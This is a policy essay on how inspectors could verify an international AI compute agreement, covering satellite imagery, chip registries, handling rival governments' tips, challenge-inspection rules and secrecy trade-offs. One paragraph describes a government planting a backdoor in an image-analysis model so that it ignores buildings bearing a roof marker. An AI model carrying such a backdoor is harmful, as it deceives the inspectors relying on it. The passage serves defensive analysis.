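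Because the method relies heavily on permits and local news, an inspectorate that copied it would probably find a larger share of American sites than of Chinese ones. This would partly offset the bias from better American tips, but only for sites that leave public records.

### What an inspectorate could add

Epoch AI has no legal right to demand information. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes that Epoch AI's chip totals come from financial reports and analysts' estimates. An agreement could instead give inspectors supplier records and a registry of every AI chip's serial number, owner and address.

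The registry would be most useful alongside the images. Suppose the cooling equipment at a declared site suggests that the site uses 100 MW, but the chips registered there would need only 60 MW. Allowing for the usual error in such estimates, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. Even 71 MW would leave 11 MW unexplained, enough for about 7,000 H100s with their cooling. The owner may have installed extra cooling for a later expansion, but inspectors would have a specific question to ask.

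Analysts could use customs data to look for the equipment a hidden site needs besides chips, such as transformers and industrial chillers. A large order from a company with no known factory would be worth checking. Two countries usually record each shipment, so a government trying to hide one would have to get its trading partner to falsify records too. Transformers that China makes for its own use would not appear in customs data.

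### Who can switch off the pictures

American companies need a license from the US government to operate imaging satellites, and the government can restrict what they sell. It is also their biggest customer, so it can ask them to limit sales without ordering them to.

In March 2025, the United States cut off Ukraine's access to some American satellite images for several days. European Space Imaging, a Munich company that sells such images, said in *EUSI Confirms Uninterrupted Satellite Imagery Support for Ukraine and European Security* (2025) that this affected only images the US government had bought and shared, and that customers who paid for their own could still get them. The company had a commercial reason to reassure people, but this distinction is why an inspectorate should buy its own images rather than accept them as a gift.

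Buying satellite images offered much less protection in 2026. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on February 28, the Californian company Planet delayed its images of the Middle East by 96 hours, and then by two weeks. Vantor, the other big American seller, also delayed or blocked images, SpaceWar reported. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) says that in April Planet began withholding its images of the region indefinitely at the US government's request. SatNews (2026) reported that the ban applied retroactively from March 9 and that the Pentagon would review images before release.

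Planet restored its service around the start of July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but American attacks resumed within days. By late November, Planet was again limiting images at Washington's request, including those of Gaza and southern Lebanon (Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026)). NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported on December 2 that the House Intelligence Committee had asked for a plan to regulate the whole industry.

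European satellite images are not fully independent of Washington either. In May, American officials asked the European Union to hold back the free images from its Sentinel satellites. In July, the EU agreed to delay images of part of the Sea of Oman by 24 hours, Geoawesome reported. Epoch AI uses the same satellites to watch construction.

A one-day delay in getting satellite images would hardly matter to inspectors watching a building that takes two years to finish, but an indefinite ban would, especially if it covered images already taken. Inspectors should therefore buy images routinely and keep copies, so that they still have the earlier evidence if a ban begins during a dispute.

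An inspectorate could also buy satellite images from rival countries. According to NEWSru.co.il, space-policy expert Kevin O'Connell pointed out that China could easily supply pictures of the areas American companies were withholding. The inspectorate could buy American images of China and Chinese images of the United States, since neither government would have much reason to block those sales, but it would then have to worry about doctored pictures.

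Journalists dealt with that problem during the war. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how The Washington Post found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at American military sites. The newspaper started with 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against images from Europe's Sentinel satellites. The Sentinel images were much less sharp, but good enough to show whether Iran's matched what was on the ground. The same check could expose a fake building, though probably not a few fake fans added to a real roof.

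Inspectors with their own satellite could choose where to point it, but they would still depend on others to build and launch it. Kelevitch notes that the United Arab Emirates' radar satellites came from a partnership with a Finnish company, and that Chinese rockets launch Pakistan's. In Kelevitch's view, Gulf states that wanted freedom from American restrictions have mostly come to depend on others instead.

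An inspectorate with its own satellite would at least keep its searches private. When inspectors order an image, the seller learns where they are looking, and the seller's government may be hiding something there. Inspectors without a satellite could conceal their real targets by also ordering images of many other places, though this would cost more.

### Where the analysts and their software come from

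Many people who can tell a cooling tower from an air-cooled chiller in a satellite image learned to do it in a national military or intelligence service. Governments also lend experts to the IAEA and pay their salaries. UNSCOM depended heavily on loaned staff, and the commission that replaced it in 1999 hired people as UN employees instead. This removed the pressure that comes from being on a government's payroll, but an employee may still hope for a government job later.

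An inspectorate that refused to hire American or Chinese analysts would lose many of the best ones, and much of the knowledge of how each country builds. It could instead hire both and assume that some of them will report to their governments. Two analysts of different nationalities could then study each image separately, with the location removed. Removing the location wouldn't always hide the country, because Chinese substations are often inside a building and American ones usually aren't.

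The inspectorate could also test its analysts, which it can't do with a rival's intelligence agency. Suppose it mixes images of 200 known data centers with images of 2,000 ordinary industrial buildings. If the analysts flag 180 of the data centers and 100 of the other buildings, their likelihood ratio is

(180 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 2,000) = 18

That is three times the ratio of 6 for the careful accuser's tip in the earlier example. It would be lower for disguised sites, so some of the test images should show disguised buildings.

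Software raises a similar problem. The strongest AI models come from American and Chinese companies, whose governments are under inspection. Researchers have shown that a developer can give a model a "backdoor", so that it works normally until it sees a particular pattern. A government could use a backdoor to make a model overlook any building with a certain mark on its roof, and ordinary tests would not reveal this unless they happened to include the mark.

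Inspectors could run an American and a Chinese model on the same images and check the buildings that the two classify differently. They should run both on their own computers, because questions sent to a company's online service would reveal the search. They could also train a small model themselves for the narrow task of recognizing data centers, as Clymer did.

### What the unit could find alone

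Images need not be very expensive. At an assumed price of $10 per square kilometer, one sharp picture of all of China would cost about $96 million, and one of the United States about the same. If free images let analysts narrow the search to the 2% of land with industry or new construction, covering both countries would cost about $4 million. Doing so four times a year would cost about $15 million, a small fraction of the test-ban organization's budget.

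Staff time is harder to reduce. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, the size at which satellite detection starts to be reliable. They say there could be up to 30,000 above 1 MW. If one analyst can check a site in a day, 20 analysts could check 1,325 sites in about three months, but 30,000 would take them almost seven years. Neither count includes data centers disguised as something else, or lookalikes such as the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified.

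Suppose a country has 10,000 industrial buildings, and ten of them secretly contain AI chips. Analysts with the test results above would flag nine of the ten, along with about 500 innocent buildings. Visiting all of them would be impractical. Now suppose trade records show suspicious deliveries to half of the hidden sites and 5% of the innocent ones. Inspectors who visited only flagged buildings with suspicious deliveries would make about 30 visits and find four or five hidden sites. (Apart from the size of the team and the published counts, these numbers are invented.)

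That would be an excellent result without any tips, but it depends on how well the analysts can recognize a disguised site. If they flagged three of the ten instead of nine, about 27 visits would find only one or two.

The unit could estimate how much it was missing by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 60 data centers, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, then the first team found 40 of the second team's 50, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the data centers, the total would be

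60 ÷ 0.8 = 75

The teams found 70 different sites between them, so about five would remain unfound. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish. It assumes that a site one team misses is no harder than average for the other team to find, which is wrong for a site that a government has hidden well. More than five sites would probably be missing, and the well-hidden ones would be the most likely to be missed.

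The unit would have a fair chance of noticing the imaginary smelter, because commercial thermal images might show that a supposedly disused building was warm. Country B could attribute the heat to a cryptocurrency company renting the building, and the analysts couldn't disprove this from outside.

Small clusters in ordinary office buildings would probably escape them, and they would learn almost nothing about which models a hidden site was training.

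## Rules for receiving a rival's tip

Inspectors who can't disprove a cover story from outside have to decide whether to ask to go in. Suppose country A tells the inspectorate that country B is running 30 MW of undeclared AI computing in one hall of a working steel mill. At 1.6 kW per H100, including cooling, that would be about 19,000 chips. Some rules for handling such a tip already exist in treaties, and others are published proposals. An inspectorate would have to write the rest itself, so the rules labeled illustrative below are examples of what it might choose.

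### Logging the tip

For example, the first rule could be that staff log the tip before anyone acts on it. They write down A's exact words, what A observed and what it inferred, and whether the 30 MW includes cooling. (If it doesn't, the hall could hold 30,000 chips.) If inspectors later find nothing in the mill, A can't claim that it meant the warehouse next door. The log also makes it harder for a nervous director to suppress a tip about a powerful country. But anyone who steals the log learns what A knows about B.

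Existing treaties require evidence with any request for an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, the accuser has to provide "all appropriate information" behind its concern. The nuclear test-ban treaty, whose text appears in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), is stricter. A request can rest only on data from the treaty's own monitoring network or technical information from national technical means, and the accuser has to hand over all the data behind it. This rule excludes rumors and invented witnesses, but it would also exclude testimony from an engineer inside the facility. An AI inspectorate needs such testimony more than the test-ban organization does, because computing doesn't produce seismic waves as an underground nuclear test does.

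The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would accept a wider range of intelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a special division to receive it. As a precedent for protecting it, they cite "originator control", under which an agency doesn't pass on a shared secret without permission from the agency that supplied it. But another clause would give the United States and China everything the inspectorate receives, unfiltered, so China could read a tip from the United States.

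One possible fix is to split each tip into a claim and the evidence for it. Inspectors could show B the claim (the address, size and dates) but would need A's permission to share the evidence. B would still object to secret evidence, as Iran has.

### One source or two

Two days later, A's ally C sends a similar warning about the same mill. Suppose inspectors initially gave the accusation a 5% chance of being true and regard both governments as careful accusers, as in the smelter example. A's tip raises that chance to 24%. If C only repeated A's intelligence, it should stay at 24%. If C's tip is independent, it should rise to 65%. If inspectors think repetition and independence are equally likely, it should rise only to 31%, because a country that repeats A's warnings would have sent this one whether or not it was true.

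For example, a rule could require every sender to state whether it collected the information itself, with inspectors treating a refusal to answer as a sign that it didn't. Inspectors can also compare mistakes. If A and C both report five cooling towers and the mill has six, C probably copied A, or both copied somebody else. A correct count in both warnings may just mean that each sender looked for itself. These checks stop A from making one intercept look like several independent sources. The burden falls mostly on C, which might have to admit that A shares intercepts with it and may prefer to send nothing.

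### Looking before asking

The inspectorate should check its own images and records before it contacts B. For example, it could give its analysts pictures of the mill and 19 similar plants without telling them which one A had named. Analysts who knew might take any new pipe for a sign of chips, much as American officials decided that pollen was a clever way to deliver poison. A blind search takes longer, though, and B may be adding chips to the hall in the meantime.

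The test-ban treaty has a milder rule of this kind. Before the members vote on an inspection, the director-general has to give them any additional information the monitoring network has about the event.

Electricity readings would help less than usual, because a steel mill might itself use 150 MW. Scher and Thiergart warn that measuring a whole site's power is ineffective if other power-hungry work shares the site. A furnace that melts scrap in batches draws power in bursts, so a load that never fell below 30 MW would look odd, but B controls the meters and could falsify the readings.

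Suppose the analysts pick out the right mill because one hall has a new transformer and extra cooling fans, which are three times as likely in a hall with hidden chips as in one without. That would raise the inspectors' belief from 31% to 58%. But A may have based its tip on the same fans, which anyone can see from space, so inspectors should ask A whether it did. If A says yes, they have learned nothing new and should stay at 31%.

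### Asking country B

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused country has ten days to answer a request for clarification. The test-ban treaty allows 48 hours, and Scher and colleagues propose five days. Asking first can spare B an inspection over something harmless, and it commits B to an explanation that inspectors can check. Here B replies that a cryptocurrency company rents the hall. A guilty government might say the same, so the reply alone is weak evidence, but inspectors can now ask for the lease and the purchase records.

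Some countries are using this step now. On November 23, 2026, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, said that several members had asked Sudan for clarification about reports of chemical weapons, according to Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency. Sudan sits on the Executive Council that is examining the allegations. It will lose its seat in May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

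The cost of asking is that B gets a warning. The 19,000 chips would fit in about 2,400 servers, so B could empty the hall in ten days by moving 240 a day. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages countries to ask first but doesn't require it, and an AI agreement could do the same because its evidence can leave on a truck. Inspectors could also ask B to explain the electricity use of several mills at once, so that B wouldn't know which one interested them. (This is another illustrative rule.)

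### Voting on an inspection

If B's answer doesn't satisfy A, A can request an inspection. The two treaties filter such requests in opposite ways.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody votes | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Votes needed | Three-quarters of the Council to stop it, within 12 hours | 30 of the Council's 51 members to approve it, within 96 hours |
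| Can the accuser or the accused vote? | No | No |
| Explanation by the accused | Optional before a request | Due within 72 hours, once the director-general asks |
| Penalty for abuse | The accuser may have to pay some of the costs | The accuser may have to pay for the preparations, and may temporarily lose the right to request inspections or sit on the Council |

The chemical weapons Council has 41 members. If A and B both had seats, 31 of the other 39 would have to agree that A's request was frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention to stop the inspection, so some bad inspections would get through. Under the test-ban treaty, A would need votes from 30 of the other 49 members. Good inspections would be easy to block, because 20 members could do it by voting no or staying away. That treaty also requires inspectors to submit a progress report within 25 days, after which a majority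 of the Council can end the inspection.

Scher and colleagues propose a much stronger filter. Their Council would have to approve every inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore veto any inspection of itself, whether abusive or justified. An accuser whose request was vetoed might turn to the "protective actions" that the draft also allows, which include sabotage and air strikes.

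The penalties target abuse rather than error. The three in the test-ban treaty apply only if the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or stops an inspection for that reason. A wouldn't face them if the inspection was completed and found nothing. That is probably wise, since a penalty heavy enough to deter every liar would also deter honest governments that aren't sure.

None of this has had a real test. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no country had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, and no request seems to have become public since the update. Members have instead asked for other missions, in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States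 and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, rather than launching air strikes a week later. Some basic preparations were also missing in May 2025, when 51 of the 193 members still hadn't named the places where inspectors could enter their country.

The test-ban treaty still isn't in force 30 years after President Clinton signed it (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*), so nobody can request an inspection under it. Inspectors therefore can't check President Trump's accusation that Russia and China have conducted nuclear tests, which both countries deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

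### Getting into the mill

Suppose the Council lets the inspection go ahead. Under the test-ban treaty, B would hear about A's request within six hours, but inspectors could take six days to arrive and another three to start work. Traces of a nuclear explosion can last that long, but B might be able to move a hall full of servers before then. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive, although an accused country with a seat on the Council would presumably hear sooner. Scher and colleagues would require access within 24 hours of the Council's decision and let officials search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. That search would be more useful if it began when inspectors first questioned B.

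Both treaties require inspectors to be as unintrusive as they can while still doing the job. Under the test-ban treaty, they should also start with the least intrusive methods and go further only as needed. B can hide unrelated secrets but has to make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. These rules limit what A can learn about B's steelmaking by sending inspectors on a pretext. But inspectors get only a partial view, and B can choose which part to hide.

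In the mill, inspectors could begin outside with a thermal camera. They could then look briefly into every room larger than 200 square meters. At the density Koopmanschap and Barten give, a room of that size holds about 1,000 H100s, so B could keep its smaller rooms closed without hiding anything like 19,000 chips in one of them. (The 200-meter rule is illustrative, and B could defeat it by spreading the chips over 19 small rooms.)

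B might also refuse entry altogether. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what was inside. This discourages stalling, but A could exploit it by accusing B of hiding computing at a site that, for military reasons, B would never open.

B lets the inspectors in, and they find thousands of computers in the hall. B repeats that these are cryptocurrency machines, which can't train AI models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests protecting trade secrets at declared data centers by having inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that someone has tampered with the monitoring. Random sampling works here too. If one in ten machines is really an AI server, inspectors who choose 30 at random have only about a 4% chance of missing them all. They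 open 30 and find only cryptocurrency machines.

### Publishing the finding

A was right that B had the computers but wrong about their purpose. Under the test-ban treaty, inspectors would show B a draft report, and B would have 48 hours to comment and to identify secrets unrelated to the inspection. Dissenting inspectors could attach their own observations. The final report would go to every member and describe how much access B had allowed. These rules stop a director from withholding an awkward result and make it harder for A to quote only the parts it likes. But every member would also learn something about the layout of B's mill.

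For illustration, the rules could also allow three verdicts: inspectors found AI chips, they saw enough to rule out a site of the reported size, or they couldn't tell. Without the third, B could claim that an inconclusive inspection had cleared it, or A could claim that the inspection proved a cover-up. Inspectors give the mill the second verdict. Staff also record the mistake in A's file, which will help them judge A's next tip.

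### Equal quotas

Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. The cap limits harassment, but B's friends could use up the visits on harmless buildings if their requests were approved. The test-ban treaty has a similar weakness, because no country has to accept more than one inspection at a time and each can last up to 130 days.

Limiting how many inspections each country can request is a better defense against nuisance accusations than against intelligence asymmetry. Suppose the United States and China could each request four a year. In the earlier example, American agencies knew of six hidden Chinese sites and Chinese agencies knew of two American ones. Inspectors would confirm four Chinese sites and two American ones, instead of six and two. The results would look less lopsided, but only because two known Chinese sites went unvisited.

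### Evidence under seal

A might be willing to hand over a file later that it can't reveal now. It could, for example, run the file through a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, and give the inspectorate only the string. If A later hands over the file, inspectors can check it by running the same procedure and comparing the strings, because changing a single letter of the file would produce a different string.

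A should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspected that the file contained only an address could hash the addresses of all 10,000 industrial buildings in B and see which hash matched.

A matching string proves that the file existed when the inspectorate logged the string, and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that anything in the file is true, because A can seal a forged photograph as easily as a real one. A could also seal many guesses and open only the best one. With 20 guesses that each had a 5% chance of being right, the chance of at least one success would be

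1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The inspectorate would therefore have to count all of A's seals and require A to open each one by a deadline, including any that were wrong. The deadline would deter a government whose source could be in danger for decades.

If A sealed each piece of evidence separately, it could open the description of the hall and keep the intercept closed. If A had correctly described the rows of machines before anyone visited, inspectors would know that it had real information about the building. In this case, the file might also show how A went wrong, for example by treating a steady 30 MW load as proof of AI chips.

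### Passing the tip through a third country

A could give its evidence to country D, which both sides trust, and let D send the tip. D could question A's analysts and tell the inspectors what it thought of the evidence without revealing its source. B would also find it harder to dismiss the warning as American or Chinese propaganda. This arrangement is also hypothetical, although both existing treaties let an accuser choose an observer from a third country if the accused agrees.

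If D only forwards the tip, it adds no evidence. A could send the same tip through three countries to make it look like three discoveries, so D should have to tell the inspectorate, in confidence, that the tip came from someone else. Forwarding the tip is also risky, because B may retaliate against D and B's spies have another place to look for the source.

### Which devices help with which problem

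| Device | Status | If A is lying | If A is mistaken | If A won't reveal its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate's own data | Partly an existing rule | Can expose the lie | Can find the mistake | Reduces the need for the source |
| Penalties for abuse | Existing rule | Deter it, if inspections can expose it | Don't help, and can discourage honest tips | Don't help, because A can't defend the tip |
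| Quotas | A cap is a published proposal; equal request quotas are an illustration | Limit the number of false tips | Encourage A to send its best leads | No effect |
| Sealed evidence | Illustration | Stops A from changing its story, but not from sealing a forgery | Can show where A went wrong | Lets A delay or limit disclosure |
| Third country | Illustration | Helps only if it examines the evidence | Helps only if it examines the evidence | Protects the source, if it keeps the secret |

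A government that refuses all of these and offers only an address can still be useful, because inspectors could add the address to their next blind search with almost no extra effort. They should be much slower to use a visit on it or to tell B that anyone has complained.

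## Two-party and many-party verification between the United States and China

Country A needs an inspectorate to believe its tip only if the inspectorate judges compliance. A treaty can instead let the rivals judge each other's compliance, and then A has to convince only its own government.

The main nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union worked this way. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of missiles, and the START treaty of 1991 cut the number of long-range ones. Each country sent its own inspectors to the other's bases and drew its own conclusions. Under the INF Treaty, each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first and 10 by the end. Each also kept inspectors at the gate of a missile factory in the other country for up to 13 years. These inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles but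 couldn't enter the factory, as Scher and colleagues note in the commentary to their draft treaty.

Argentina and Brazil chose a joint agency instead. Both had enriched uranium in secret until the 1980s, when their presidents began visiting each other's plants. In 1991, they set up ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The agency answers to a commission with two members from each country. The IAEA also takes part and reaches its own conclusions.

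| | INF and START | ABACC | IAEA | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects | Each country's inspectors and satellites | Each country's inspectors, working for a joint agency | International staff, with tips from governments | A shared technical body, and each power's own agencies |
| Who judges | Each government for itself | The joint commission, and the IAEA separately | A board of 35 countries | The United States and China, jointly and each for itself |
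| Who sees the evidence | The two governments | Both governments and the IAEA | IAEA staff; members get reports | Both powers see everything; others see what the two allow |

### Judging for yourself

Suppose A's intelligence agency tells its own government about the smelter. The government can ask who the source is, how often that source has been right and what the agency is unsure about. Unlike a rival government, it doesn't have to work out whether A is lying. The agency can still be wrong, and a minister can still exaggerate its findings, but most of the difficulty with a rival's tip disappears.

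Under the INF Treaty, a government could also inspect a site without making an accusation, by using one of its inspections for the year. Those inspections covered only sites on an agreed list, so the parties had to rely on satellites and spies to find anything else. A two-party AI agreement could also let each side visit a few unlisted buildings each year without giving a reason. A would then never have to reveal what it knew about the smelter. But B couldn't tell whether A suspected hidden chips or wanted to look at a missile plant, so B would want to allow very few visits.

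Unequal intelligence would do a different kind of damage in a two-party agreement, where there is no inspectorate to publish a lopsided verdict. If American agencies found six of ten hidden Chinese sites and Chinese agencies found two of ten American ones, China would know less about whether the United States was complying, and it might reasonably ask for more visits than it granted.

### What two countries can't settle

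The INF Treaty ended in a dispute that no neutral body could resolve. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. It didn't publicly name the missile until 2017, partly to protect its sources. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the treaty. The treaty had a commission for such complaints, but only the treaty's parties sat on it. America's NATO allies endorsed the charge against Russia in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty the following August.

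Washington didn't need a neutral finding to satisfy itself, but one would have helped everyone else decide whom to believe. Such a finding would matter more with AI. If the United States accused China of hiding a data center, the Dutch and South Korean governments might have to decide whether to stop equipment sales to China based only on the two rivals' claims.

Inspections limited to the United States and China would also miss computing in third countries. ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies is abroad. The INF Treaty faced a similar problem because many American missiles were in Western Europe, so five host countries signed a separate agreement to admit Soviet inspectors. Malaysia could do the same for data centers, although a country with hundreds of commercial sites might be less willing than one with a few missile bases.

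Two powers could also quietly agree to overlook each other's violations, and outsiders couldn't tell this from honest compliance. In Brazil and Argentina, the IAEA reduces this risk by inspecting alongside ABACC, the two countries' joint nuclear inspection agency. An AI agreement that excluded all outsiders would have no such check.

### A draft with two judges

In their November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues combine a shared technical body with two national verification efforts. To stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities, they would have countries ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek's V3 seems to have used. Anyone planning a run above 10^22, which 16 H100s could finish in about a week, would have to report it first. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so either government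 could block a run in any member country.

Within 120 days, each country would move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site and give the technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. The body would also coordinate tracking of new chips from the factory onward.

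The technical body would not be neutral in the way the IAEA tries to be. The Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China, would fund the body's regular budget and appoint its director-general, whom it could also recall. Either country could veto the body's decisions.

The technical body also wouldn't have an intelligence service. Scher and colleagues think it would be unprecedented to create one good enough to reassure governments, and unnecessary because governments would be watching one another anyway. The United States and China would therefore each run an independent verification effort based on their existing agencies. To support these efforts, the body would give both powers everything it received or produced, unfiltered.

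The no-filtering rule conflicts with the draft's protections for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to reveal whistleblowers' names only when strictly necessary. But if the engineer in a Chinese smelter signs a message to the body, that rule would require the body to forward it to Beijing. The draft allows anonymous reports, which helps, though a description of the cooling pipes might be enough to identify the engineer. The no-filtering rule needs an explicit exception for whistleblowers.

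An agreement could give foreign inspectors less physical access to military and intelligence sites and use more automated monitoring there. This would make the agreement easier to sign, but a government could also hide a project most easily at those sites.

### Does sharing everything close the gap?

Take the ten hidden sites in each country again. Suppose the technical body's registers and chip records would reveal 30% of hidden sites in either country, regardless of which ones the agencies had already found. (This figure is invented.) American agencies would miss four Chinese sites in ten without the records, and Chinese agencies would miss eight American ones. With the records, the shares they find become

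United States: 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72%

China: 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%

The United States would know about roughly seven Chinese sites and China about four American ones. The American lead would shrink from 3:1 to about 1.6:1.

This assumes that both countries can use the records equally well. American analysts could compare China's register with their own export files, while China has no export files on American buyers. If the Americans could find 50% of hidden sites from the records and the Chinese 10%, their total shares would be 80% and 28%, so the American lead would still be almost three to one. The lead seems more likely to narrow somewhat, because the factory records would also cover American purchases.

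Sharing tips would help much less than sharing records. If the United States sent the body a tip about a Chinese building, China would learn only that the United States knew about the building, and could start moving the equipment out. Each power would therefore keep its best intelligence about the other to itself. Tips about third countries would be more useful, because if one power reported a hidden site in Malaysia, both would know about it.

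The draft would give both countries much better evidence, but that might not lead to more inspections either, because China could veto visits to all seven sites Washington had found. Washington could then leave the agreement or resort to an air strike, which the draft allows as a "protective action". No judge could settle a disagreement about the evidence. The Council would review the strike afterward, but it decides by consensus, so the country that carried out the strike could presumably block any finding against itself.

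### When useful evidence exposes secrets

In Daley's summary, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to show that a state is complying can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when satellites aren't enough and inspectors have to enter buildings where banned and permitted work happen side by side.

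Daley places AI computing between missile silos and fermenters in how hard it is to inspect. Silos are fairly easy because they are large, stay in one place and don't look like much else. Fermenters are harder because they can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster of thousands of chips is conspicuous, but it may run a chatbot and do work for an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector who checks a training run there could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power and which sites its military depends on.

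Gan's model of an AI pause can show how this might prevent a deal. In that model, compliance is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, so a country would accept losing up to 1.5 in exposed secrets. Monitoring has to catch about 32% of cheating to deter it. Suppose, using invented figures, that complete access would catch 80% of cheating and expose secrets worth 3, and that partial access does both in proportion. Inspectors would then need 32 ÷ 80, or 40%, of complete access. That would expose secrets worth 1.2, which is below the 1.5 limit, so a deal is possible.

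Now give the inspectors better AI. Complete access would catch 90% of cheating, so they need only about 35% of it. But the same AI can infer more from whatever they see, and the secrets exposed by complete access are now worth 5. The cost to the host rises to

0.35 × 5 ≈ 1.8

This is more than 1.5, so the deal fails even though the monitoring has improved. Daley argues that this can happen with AI agreements. Records of which chips were out of order, for example, might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can also store today's records and analyze them with future models, so the host has to worry about inferences that nobody can make yet.

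If better AI raised the value of the exposed secrets only from 3 to 4, the loss would be 1.4 and the deal would survive. Whether better monitoring helps depends on which grows faster, inspectors' ability to detect violations or their ability to infer secrets.

Daley's remedy is "filterability". Inspectors would collect only what they need to check a particular claim, and the host could verify what they had collected, kept and passed on. Daley says researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers this unproven for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Scher and colleagues' no-filtering rule is nearly the opposite.

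### Accepting the leaks or preventing them

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. They would accept most of the resulting leaks, arguing that these would do little further harm because states can already steal such secrets by hacking companies or recruiting their staff.

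Choussat and Khoja are probably right that the laboratories leak. But a thief gets only part of the material, late, and has to guess the rest, while an inspector with a company login could read it all and ask questions. The country with the better models would also give away more than the other. Choussat and Khoja rely on chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data to find projects outside the known companies, so their inspectors would still need outside help to find the smelter.

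Cryptography might prevent some of the leaks. Lawfare describes methods that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without showing the data. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, posted by Tsinghua University in China, likewise points out that cryptography can prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

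*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes what such a system would need. Countries would install devices in their data centers to help check what the chips do. They would also build a "mutually verified data center", whose hardware and code both sides had examined. It could process one country's secret records and reveal to the other only whether they showed compliance with the rules.

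Harack and colleagues deliberately made their task hard by assuming that developers can split training among many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules cover even secret military uses. They conclude that, under these assumptions, nobody could verify rules on data-center computing today, but five years of serious work could make it possible. Choussat and Khoja think two governments could start now. The disagreement is mostly about secrecy. Governments can begin with human inspectors if they will let a rival read their companies' files. Otherwise, they have to wait for the devices.

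Harack and colleagues consider satellites and spies useful for learning the broad shape of a rival's computing, but of limited use for learning what the chips are doing. Cryptographic checks can show that a declared data center obeyed the rules, but they can't cover a hidden one because it would have no device installed.

### The case against any deal

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any such agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that China wants one because it is behind and intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't have to. They cite China's record on trade agreements, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms-control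 treaties.

They also think verification is almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign or a protein design without any change an inspector could see. (According to a note at the end, Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They would instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing for as long as possible.

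A Chinese company that cheated would have less to fear from lawsuits, journalists and its own employees than an American one would. This legal asymmetry is a good reason for the United States to insist on inspections, since it couldn't rely on Chinese courts. The point about models is also right for rules on how people use them, but it is much weaker for a limit on training, which takes thousands of chips for months.

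The Soviet record supports half of the argument. The Soviet Union cheated by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but American satellites found it before it was finished, and the Soviets eventually tore it down. Dodge and Hochberg also say that arms-control treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered. This claim is hard to reconcile with the years American inspectors spent outside a Soviet missile factory.

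Their alternative has a verification problem too. They describe export controls as leaky and cite others' estimates that the West's control over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. To enforce a ban on selling chips to China, Washington would have to find smuggled chips without a Chinese declaration to compare them with or the right to enter buildings.

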